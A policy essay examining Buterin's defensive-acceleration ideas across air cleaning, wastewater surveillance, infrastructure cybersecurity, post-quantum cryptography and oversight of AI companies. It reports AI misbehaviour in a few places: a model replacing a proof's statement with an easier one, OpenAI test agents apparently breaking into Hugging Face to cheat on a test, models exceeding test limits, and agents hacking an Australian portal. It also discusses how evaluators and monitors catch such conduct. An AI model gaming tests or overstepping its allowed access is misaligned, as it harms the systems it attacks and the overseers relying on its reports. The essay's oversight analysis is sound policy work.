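In 2023 ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, which sets a target for how much clean air each person needs when the risk of infection is high. The target for a classroom is 40 cubic feet a minute per person. Outdoor air and air cleaned by a filter or lamp both count toward the total, so owners can choose the cheapest method.

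Suppose a class has 25 pupils and a teacher. They need 1,040 cubic feet of clean air a minute, and an ordinary ventilation system might supply 390. Three portable air purifiers that each clean 220 cubic feet a minute would close the gap. At $200 each, they would cost $600, plus replacement filters every year.

The standard is a good example of private experts and government working together. A private society wrote it in a few months after the White House asked for one. But it is voluntary unless a government puts it into law, and someone else has to decide when the risk is high enough to turn on the extra filters. A manager can decide for a single office, but a health department would normally have to decide for a city's schools, and parents would have to believe the department.

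Building codes can make clean air compulsory without giving officials any information about the people inside, but they take effect slowly. If a code applied only to new buildings and a country replaced 2% of its buildings a year, the code would take 25 years to cover half of them. To move faster, a government would have to require changes to existing buildings, which owners would resist, or pay for the changes itself.

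American schools show that public funding isn't enough without the capacity to use it. Congress gave them about $190 billion in pandemic relief, which they could spend on ventilation, among many other things. In a federal survey in early 2022, only 39% of schools had replaced or upgraded their ventilation systems, and 28% used high-efficiency portable filters in classrooms. Opening windows and moving activities outdoors were much more common. Many districts had no engineer to plan the work, contractors were busy, and equipment arrived late.

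Volunteers found a cheaper solution. In August 2020 Richard Corsi, an engineer, and Jim Rosenthal, who ran a filter company, designed a purifier made from a box fan, four or five furnace filters and tape. It costs about $60 to $100, and anyone can copy the design. In tests it has cleaned at least 600 cubic feet of air a minute, nearly enough for the imaginary classroom above, although it is noisy at full speed. Parents and students built thousands of them. Connecticut later approved $11.5 million to supply similar kits to public schools, so classrooms could get purifiers even if parents had no time to build them.

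Falling prices can raise coverage further, especially if buyers get an everyday benefit. A family may buy a filter because of wildfire smoke or a child's asthma, and the filter will also remove viruses. Smoke alarms spread in a similar way, from fewer than a quarter of American homes in 1977 to about three-quarters by 1984, as prices fell and many places began to require them. But an alarm mainly protects the household that buys it, while much of a filter's benefit goes to other people, so private buyers will purchase too few filters.

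Falling prices and voluntary adoption could plausibly protect half of the population, the share needed to contain a virus like the original Covid-19. Protecting 90% or more almost certainly needs public money or legal requirements, because the last buildings to get filters will be those whose owners can't afford them or don't care.

### Who can act on an alarm

Buterin's 2042 scenario also includes early detection through wastewater. Many viruses pass from infected people into the sewers, often before those people see a doctor. One sample from a treatment plant can cover a whole city without identifying anybody, so it is far less intrusive than testing people one by one. Wastewater testing misses the roughly one in five American homes that aren't connected to a sewer.

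The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020. It combines data from more than a thousand sites that take part voluntarily. State and local health departments collect much of the data, and the CDC publishes the results. In 2023 the CDC gave Verily, a sister company of Google, a five-year, $38 million contract for testing. The system depends on the federal budget, and for the 2026 fiscal year the White House proposed cutting its funding from about $125 million to about $25 million. Congress can reject the proposal, but health departments can't easily hire laboratory scientists when they may lose four-fifths of the funding.

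Private and nonprofit projects provide some insurance. WastewaterSCAN, run by researchers at Stanford and Emory universities with philanthropic money, tests samples from well over 100 treatment plants and publishes the results. Biobot, a company, sells its analysis to governments and businesses and decides how much of its data to release. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio, reads all the genetic material in a sample. The usual test, PCR, can find only viruses whose sequences scientists already know, so a government testing for flu and Covid-19 could miss an engineered virus that the Observatory might notice. The Observatory's money comes largely from donors worried about catastrophic pandemics, who could also stop funding it.

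These independent projects partly fulfill Buterin's hope that no single government could hide an outbreak. But most depend on treatment plants for samples, and local governments own most of the large plants in the United States.

Detecting a virus doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. In March 2024, American officials confirmed that bird flu had infected dairy cows. WastewaterSCAN's researchers found genetic traces of the same type of flu in sewage from Texas cities where flu levels had risen unexpectedly. They could publish this but had no authority to enter a farm and test the cows. The Department of Agriculture could require tests, and in April it required them for dairy cows about to cross state lines. But it didn't order nationwide milk testing until December, by which time the virus had reached hundreds of herds.

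A smaller institution can act faster if it controls the building. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage from one dormitory. It tested all 311 people who lived or worked there, found two who were infected without symptoms, and moved them into isolation. The university had a laboratory, spare rooms and authority over its students, and few apartment buildings have any of these.

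In 2022 scientists found poliovirus in the sewage of London and the New York area. British officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every London child aged one to nine. The virus had already paralyzed a young man in Rockland County, north of New York City. The state declared an emergency and let more kinds of health workers give the vaccine. But parents still had to agree, and in one part of the county only 37% of children under two were up to date with their polio vaccinations.

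## Protecting infrastructure from cyberattack

Hospitals, water plants and power companies still run many programs with flaws for which fixes have long existed, although software should be the easiest of d/acc's defenses to spread, since a copy costs almost nothing and needs no factory. Buterin expects technology to make such flaws rare. Even if he is right, someone has to install the better software on the machines that people depend on most.

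### Why Buterin expects defenders to win

Many security professionals think attackers have a lasting advantage because defenders have to deal with every serious flaw in a network, while an intruder needs only one. Vitalik Buterin argued in July 2025, however, that the "endgame" favors defense, because if everyone has a good AI bug-finder, developers will run it before each release and attackers who run the same tool afterwards will find nothing new. He accepts that an attacker who had the only such tool would find lots of bugs in the short term.

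He also expects programmers to use formal verification much more, which means proving mathematically that code does what it should. A proof covers every possible input, while ordinary tests only try a sample. Even a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible pairs of inputs, too many to test individually.

Computers have been able to check such proofs for nearly sixty years, but writing them was so tedious that few programmers bothered. In *Vitalik*, Buterin (2026) expects AI to write them. A separate program checks each step, so the programmer doesn't have to trust the AI, but she does have to read the statement it proved. Buterin once caught a model replacing the statement he had given it with an easier one.

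Buterin doesn't expect all software to become this reliable, since AI will also produce a lot of careless code. He imagines a small, proven core that controls everything important, surrounded by messier programs that run in sandboxes. A sandbox gives a program only the permissions it needs, so a flaw in a game can't expose the player's bank details. He also wants manufacturers to build critical chips in ways outsiders can verify, because even software proven correct can fail on a faulty or sabotaged chip.

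Publicly funded researchers have shown on a small scale that mathematically verified software can help resist cyberattack. In 2009 an Australian laboratory completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later paid engineers to put seL4 into an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who were given control of one of the helicopter's less critical programs could not reach the flight controls.

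Proofs can still miss errors. Buterin describes a partly verified cryptography library that produced different keys on different types of computer, because nobody had finished verifying the code for some chips. In other cases, programmers forgot to state a property that mattered. No proof can show that a program does what people wanted, because they can't write all their intentions down as mathematics.

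Buterin's evidence for the long-term trend is weak. His 2025 essay relies on a graph of bugs per thousand lines of code, which came from an AI-written survey and assumed top-quality security techniques. The graph is little help in judging the security of a twenty-year-old controller in a water plant. Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most experts.

In September 2026 he said that he was optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term but saw the transition as the main problem, Crowdfund Insider (2026) reported. A month later, according to iProUP, he wrote that the world needed as much time as possible to review old code and formally verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrived. That time may be short. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (CyberScoop), and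 predicted that advanced AI hacking abilities would be widely available within the year.

### The delay between a fix and its installation

In 2024 the phone company Verizon analyzed security flaws that attackers were already using. It found that 85% of the cases it tracked were still unpatched 30 days after a patch came out, 47% after 60 days, and 8% after a year. Attackers move much faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that they took an average of five days to start exploiting a newly patched flaw in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019.

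Better bug-finding can make this gap more dangerous for a while. A skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what the developer fixed, and AI speeds up the comparison. If AI also helps a supplier release forty fixes a month instead of ten, its customers have four times as many to install.

In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry spread through computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier. The attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England, and the National Health Service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Auditors later found that officials had told the trusts to install the fix, but that the health department had no formal way to check whether they had.

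Both sides can cite WannaCry. The National Health Service is public provision on a huge scale, and it failed at the basic task of keeping its computers updated. WannaCry also exploited a flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret to use for spying, until somebody obtained and published the agency's tools. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old researcher in England, did more than any government to stop the outbreak by finding and triggering a way to switch it off, though hospitals that had installed the fix in March were already protected.

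Attackers often succeed by using known weaknesses. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI and Partners Detail Gunra Ransomware Tactics* (2026) describes a criminal group that was still getting in through two flaws cataloged in 2024 and 2025. The group's victims included health care organizations and utilities. Russian government hackers have been searching for routers with default or widely known passwords, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Russian State-Backed Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers in Critical Infrastructure, Agencies Warn*. A mathematical proof that its software is correct won't protect a router whose owner never changed the default password, but the manufacturer could have given each router a different password.

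Operators sometimes have good reasons to delay updates. A water plant can't stop its pumps every week, and its engineers may need the supplier to confirm that an update won't break the controls. A central system that installs updates for everyone can also spread a faulty one to many operators at once. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines canceled thousands of flights.

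Many water utilities are too small to employ a security specialist. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most of them serve fewer than 3,300 people. If a system has 1,200 customers who each pay $600 a year, its revenue is $720,000. A security budget of 1% would be $7,200, far less than one specialist's salary. Some utilities may spend even less. In a 2021 survey of about 600 American water utilities, nearly two-fifths spent less than 1% of their budget on securing their office computers.

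Larger water systems can be vulnerable too. In 2024 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scanned 1,062 of them from the outside and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97, which together served about 27 million people.

Good defenses sometimes spread without any government. In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that an AI model had helped find. Most users didn't have to do anything, because Firefox updates itself. A nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began giving websites free digital certificates in 2015 and automated their renewal. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection then rose from about 40% to about 80% in five years. Google helped by making its Chrome browser label unencrypted sites "not secure". Website owners had little choice but to respond, so the increase depended partly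 on Google's power over the web.

### A shared catalog and a shrinking agency

A hospital can't look for a security flaw if its supplier and its security software use different names for it. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program has given each publicly known flaw a number. The program is quite decentralized, with more than 450 companies, open-source projects and other organizations assigning the numbers, but the US government pays the nonprofit MITRE to run it.

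On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned in a leaked letter that its contract to run the program that numbers software flaws would expire the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the program, extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Without the extension, new flaws would soon have gone without agreed numbers, and companies around the world would have found it harder to tell which fixes they needed.

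Some members of the program's board responded by announcing a nonprofit foundation to take it over. The European Union opened its own database in May, and a Luxembourg group started a system in which independent organizations can issue their own numbers. These are useful backups, but a catalog is valuable only if everyone uses the same one. The sensible remedy would be to keep a single catalog and have several governments and companies pay for it.

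CISA also keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to use and orders civilian federal agencies to fix them by a deadline. Bitsight, a company that scans networks from the outside, found that organizations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on this list and 621 days to fix others. Federal agencies were more likely than other organizations to meet the deadlines. Some of the difference may come from publicity, but the orders probably helped.

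CISA can order federal agencies to respond to a cyber threat, but it has no such power over hospitals or water companies. When attackers exploited Cisco networking equipment in early 2026, it ordered the agencies to act and could only urge everyone else to do the same. HSToday's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* quotes the agency's acting director complaining that its experts were working without pay because of a budget dispute.

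CISA had already lost many of its experts. It began 2025 with about 3,400 employees, and roughly a third had left by the end of the year. Republicans were angry about its earlier work with social media companies on false election claims, and called that work censorship. Defensive accelerationists could take this as a warning to keep an agency's scope narrow, because one that had dealt only with technical flaws would have given politicians fewer reasons to cut it.

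State and local governments also lost help. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a nonprofit, gave thousands of them free warnings and monitoring until its federal funding ended in September 2025 and it began charging membership fees. In 2021 Congress created a four-year, $1 billion grant program for state and local cybersecurity. At least 80% of the money had to go to local governments, an average of only about $2,200 a year for each of the country's roughly 90,000. The program's authority lapsed in the fall of 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily.

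Federal help can matter a great deal to a small utility. In November 2023, an FBI agent called the manager of a public utility that supplies power and water to Littleton, Massachusetts, and a neighboring town, and told him that hackers had broken into his network. The hackers turned out to be linked to the Chinese government and had been inside for more than 300 days. The utility could not have known what American intelligence agencies knew about that group. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes new channels for passing this kind of information to CISA and to industry, but a utility would still need someone who can take the warning and knows how to respond.

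### Rules for owners and manufacturers

In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from two associations of water utilities, which objected to the cost and said the agency had exceeded its authority. A court blocked the rule in July and the EPA withdrew it in October. The following month, hackers linked to the Iranian government took over equipment at a small water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA said the attackers probably exploited poor password security, including a default password. Workers switched to manual control and the water stayed safe.

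The power grid has had binding rules for much longer. A blackout in 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress let regulators enforce reliability standards. Owners of important control systems must now check for new security fixes at least every 35 days, and then have another 35 days to install them or plan another way to reduce the risk. In 2019 regulators approved a $10 million fine against one company for 127 violations. Most large power companies can recover their security costs through customers' bills. The rules do not cover most local distribution lines.

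The European Union regulates many more owners through its NIS2 directive, which covers 18 sectors, including energy, health and water. Organizations must manage their cyber risks and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident. The most important ones face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But 23 of the 27 member countries missed the October 2024 deadline for turning the directive into national law, and 19 still hadn't finished in May 2025. It is too early to know whether NIS2 has prevented attacks.

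NIS2 generally exempts organizations with fewer than 50 employees and €10 million or less in revenue. This spares village water companies requirements they couldn't meet, but it also leaves some of the weakest systems unprotected. Buterin's idea of holding owners liable when someone hijacks their equipment would leave the same gap, because a utility that can't afford an engineer still couldn't hire one under threat of a lawsuit.

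The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with this problem better because it puts duties on manufacturers, so a small water company benefits without having to do much itself. From September 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, companies that sell connected products in the EU must design them securely and provide security updates for as long as people are likely to use them, normally at least five years.

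The Cyber Resilience Act fits d/acc quite well, since officials inspect products and learn nothing about the people who use them. Open-source groups feared that early drafts would make volunteers liable for software they gave away, so lawmakers exempted noncommercial projects and created lighter duties for the foundations that support them. But the law doesn't require anyone to replace the insecure equipment that utilities already own, and some of it will run for decades.

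### Who gets the best tools first

DARPA has already paid people to develop the kind of bug-finder that Buterin wants. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. Organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source software. In the final, seven teams' systems searched about 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and correctly fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced fixes for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

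The challenge awarded $29.5 million in prizes. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day DARPA announced the winners. This is a good model for d/acc because the government described a problem and paid for results, private teams competed to solve it, and anyone could use what they made. DARPA also offered $1.4 million for using the tools in software that critical infrastructure relies on, so officials knew that releasing the code wouldn't be enough.

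By 2026 private companies had better tools for finding software bugs, but they didn't give them to everyone. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

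No hospital or water utility was among the named partners. This was reasonable because one fix to Windows can protect thousands of hospitals, and most utilities couldn't have used the model well. But a private company also decided which public agency would see the tool first. Axios reported that the NSA had access, while CISA, the agency that helps hospitals and water plants, initially did not.

When it announced the project, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found did not yet have a fix. Fixing flaws now took longer than finding them, even without counting the time needed to install the fixes.

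Programs like Glasswing restrict who can use a model instead of how it is used. Buterin dislikes this approach, but it gives defenders some of the time he says they need. iProUP reports that an open model from Moonshot AI scored 32.2% on one test of hacking ability in July, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models. If outsiders catch up within about a year, a short head start for defenders is easier to justify than a permanent list of approved users.

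Much of the repair work falls on the people who maintain open-source software, most of whom are unpaid. In December 2021, a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a free logging tool built into thousands of other products. Its volunteer maintainers released a fix about two weeks after they heard of the problem. An American government review board later reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw in its own systems. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

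AI can also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026, he stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws because too many people were sending him worthless ones written by AI. He has also praised researchers who used AI carefully and found real bugs. Free tools help maintainers most when someone also pays them to check the results.

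In 2024 the organizers of DEF CON, a large hacker conference, started Franklin, a project to match volunteer security experts with small water systems. About 350 people offered to help, and the first round covered five utilities in four states. If every volunteer could look after two utilities, they would reach about 700 of the country's 50,000 water utilities. Companies have more money, and since 2024 Microsoft has offered free or discounted security services to rural hospitals. More than 550 hospitals had joined by March 2025, but a company can end such an offer at any time.

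### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and lets a device check that an update comes from its manufacturer. A large enough quantum computer could break older methods, such as RSA. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can store encrypted messages today and read them later if one is built. Engineers therefore have to update billions of devices to replace methods that still work, before the danger is obvious.

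The replacement came from an unusually open process. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited anyone to propose new methods. Cryptographers spent years trying to break one another's designs, and NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. NIST had good reason to be open, because in 2006 it had approved a random-number generator, designed by the NSA, that many cryptographers came to suspect of containing a back door. It withdrew the recommendation in 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks had strengthened the suspicion.

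On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. Its unreleased models had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the underlying problems. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company said the method was faster in theory, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. It had no practical consequences for today's systems.

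Two days later, the NSA urged the owners of military and intelligence systems to move to the new methods faster. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) issued a joint statement about recent discoveries by American AI companies. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies said the discoveries affected the security of some cryptography now in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, published their own statement supporting a faster move.

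The agencies didn't say which cryptography was affected, so only a small group knows whether they meant the research Anthropic had published or something more serious. Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that he couldn't give all the details yet. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but it means everyone else has to trust a few companies and spy agencies, which is the situation Buterin wants cryptography to prevent.

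Anthropic still recommended the post-quantum standards, even though its own research had slightly lowered its long-term confidence in them. Stopping the move to them would leave organizations on RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources, as the cryptographer Daniele Micciancio pointed out in comments reported by Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Other experts advised combining several methods and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one of them.

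The government's power to act on the warning varies greatly. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for military and intelligence systems must use quantum-resistant methods. An order President Trump signed in June sets deadlines for civilian agencies. Free Press Journal describes it as moving the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes a narrower requirement, that agencies upgrade their high-value systems for certain uses by 2030 or 2031. For private infrastructure, it mentions only help and encouragement.

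| | Can set deadlines for | Can compel |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Military and intelligence systems | Their owners, and suppliers who want to sell to them |
| White House | Civilian federal agencies | Those agencies |
| CISA | Urgent fixes at civilian agencies | Those agencies |
| Large technology companies | Their own products | Customers, by dropping older methods |

The change will be harder to fund than to announce. In 2024 the White House estimated that civilian agencies would need about $7.1 billion to make it by 2035. The December statement describes companies in energy, health care and other critical sectors as responsible for the security of their services, and says the government will ensure they have the information and capabilities they need. It is unclear whether that includes money. ONCD, which helps to lead the effort, has only a few dozen employees, according to Horizon Launchpad's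 *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Existing regulators could order power companies to upgrade, but the EPA's defeat in 2023 suggests that it would be much harder to require upgrades from water utilities.

Even capable agencies may struggle. The Federal Aviation Administration has asked industry for help upgrading air traffic control and expects trouble with its older equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action* (2026).

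The change is already well advanced on the web. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that 73% of human traffic to Cloudflare's network uses quantum-resistant encryption. Most of these users never chose it. Browser makers and Cloudflare turned it on for them, using methods that a public agency had standardized. The figure covers only Cloudflare's network, but it shows how quickly a few companies can deploy a defense when they control both ends of a connection.

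In the devices inside a power station, the code that checks updates may be part of the hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that a bad purchase now could "require costly hardware replacement." If equipment lasts 20 years and owners replace it at a steady rate, a rule that covers only new purchases will reach a fifth of it in four years, and someone would have to pay to replace the rest sooner.

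Buterin may well be right that inventors can give defenders the advantage, and governments don't have to do all the inventing. Deployment also works well without governments where a supplier can update everyone's software remotely and cheaply, but it works badly where thousands of separate owners have old equipment and no spare staff, as in much of the water supply and many hospitals. Those owners would benefit more from a competent person visiting twice a year than from a perfect tool for finding bugs.

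Rural America already has technicians who travel between small water systems and help to run them. The Department of Agriculture has paid for these "circuit riders" since 1980. They work for local associations and have no power to give orders. Members of Congress have proposed adding cybersecurity specialists to the program. If each specialist cost $150,000 a year and looked after 50 systems, 800 of them could cover 40,000 small systems for $120 million a year. This would be a form of public provision that gives the federal government almost no new power.

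## Who can oversee advanced AI

A specialist who visits a water plant can improve its security without gaining much power over anyone, but overseeing an AI company is harder to separate from controlling it. An official who tests an unreleased model learns what it can do before the public does, and one who can block its release can ask for favors in return for approval. In 2026, critics who want governments to check AI companies and defensive accelerationists who distrust governments with that power both found good evidence for their views.

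### Access, skill and legal power

An overseer needs access to the model, preferably before its release, and people skilled enough to find out what it can do. It also needs a way to obtain information the company would rather keep private, such as records of accidents. If a model proves too dangerous, somebody has to be able to delay its release or withdraw it. At the end of 2026, no institution was strong in all four respects.

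Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on developers to cooperate, and they can refuse. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given the British institute and its American counterpart early access to its o3 model.

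The American center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. That would pay for 25 researchers at $400,000 a year each, including computing. A new director arrived in April 2026 and left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research.

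Congress may give the center more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the center into law. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in November that House Republicans hoped to pass a bill giving the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

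The European Union's AI Office has far more legal power. It is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 employees in 2025, though many of them don't test models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

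The EU's AI Office has legal powers but still needs outside expertise. In 2025 the European Commission offered about €9 million in contracts to specialists who would help the office assess the most serious risks. The office's powers are also limited, because models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and a company that withdraws a model from Europe can keep running it in California.

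Private evaluators have the skill, and some now have unusually good access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California, announced on its blog in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is seven times the American center's annual funding, though donors may pay it over several years. METR has no legal power and sees only what companies agree to show it.

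In the past, AI companies agreed to very little outside oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warned readers not to assume that METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude, because METR had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

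| | People and money | Access to models | Can demand information | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Legal right to test | Yes, with fines | Yes, within the EU |
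| METR (private) | About $71 million in commitments | By contract | No | No |

Open models avoid some of these problems because anyone can test them without permission. But outsiders can't test a company's unreleased models unless the company cooperates or a law compels it to.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research documented the incident. After an American plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and publish its conclusions whether or not the airline agrees. No American agency had that job for AI, so the public depended on nonprofits, which depended on OpenAI for much of their evidence. The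 Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to produce documents and has opened an investigation into the AI industry, but it enforces consumer and competition law and doesn't specialize in AI accidents.

The intrusion also supports d/acc's case for open models, because restrictions meant to keep hacking tools from criminals can also keep them from the criminals' targets. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) reported that restrictions had kept the victim from using closed models, and that it used open ones to fix its security. The previous month, the White House had restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced technology, fearing that its ability to find flaws could destabilize the world's financial system.

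Government testers might not have prevented the attack, because testing a dangerous model is itself risky. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found models going beyond the intended limits of their tests. Earlier in the year, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Governments aren't always safer. In 2015 the US personnel office lost the records of 21.5 million people to hackers.

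Public testers were more useful with Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented on 16 July. The British and American institutes evaluated it together and published their results the same month. They compared it with closed American models and also found that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which iProUP describes as the most capable open model until June. They didn't need Moonshot's permission, since anyone can download the model.

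Few people could have repeated the test on their own equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 44 top gaming cards. A university could rent the machines and check the results independently, but a public institute can run such tests routinely and publish the results for people who can't.

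The institutes could warn people about Kimi K3 but couldn't recall it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #178* that the White House considered banning Chinese open models from the United States. Such a ban would have burdened law-abiding American users and done nothing about copies abroad. Governments can therefore contribute more by testing open models and preparing for them than by banning them.

OpenAI was late in telling Australia's government about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Edouard Harris, a cofounder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, mentioned "agents hacking the Australian government" alongside the Hugging Face attack in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Australia had announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, but testers can't examine an incident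 until they know about it.

Better defensive technology would help here, because the operator of a portal that detects intruders doesn't have to wait for a foreign company to report them. A legal duty to report quickly would also help, but Australia would struggle to enforce it against a company based in San Francisco unless it could threaten that company's business in Australia.

### Evaluators inside the companies

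On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing." ABC News reported that by November his administration still hadn't said how it would monitor them. The government had used its influence to get a promise but had little capacity to check whether the companies kept it.

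Anthropic went further than the other companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them. No law required any of this, so it is evidence that public pressure and private expertise can open a company to outside scrutiny.

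Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. Those at the lowest of its three access levels investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level while it reviews Anthropic's assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks and seriously misbehave in 20 of them. Six evaluators who each read 21 records a day would get through about 10,000 in four months, or 1% of them. If they chose the records at random, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20 cases. They could use software to pick out suspicious records, but then they would need to know whether it misses cases. Testing the company's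 monitoring system may therefore be a better use of their time than reading records.

Krell compared the six with the larger teams of government examiners who work inside big American banks. A bank can't choose or dismiss those examiners. But even they don't always get a bank to fix problems in time. Supervisors had found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, but 31 of their warnings were still unresolved when it collapsed in 2023.

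On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they broke this promise. Apollo has a team of six for four months, while Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It had proposed a broader survey covering incidents like the Hugging Face attack. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

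OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining employees may now hesitate to speak freely to evaluators. METR can't protect employees who do, but a legislature can make it illegal to punish them. California already protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

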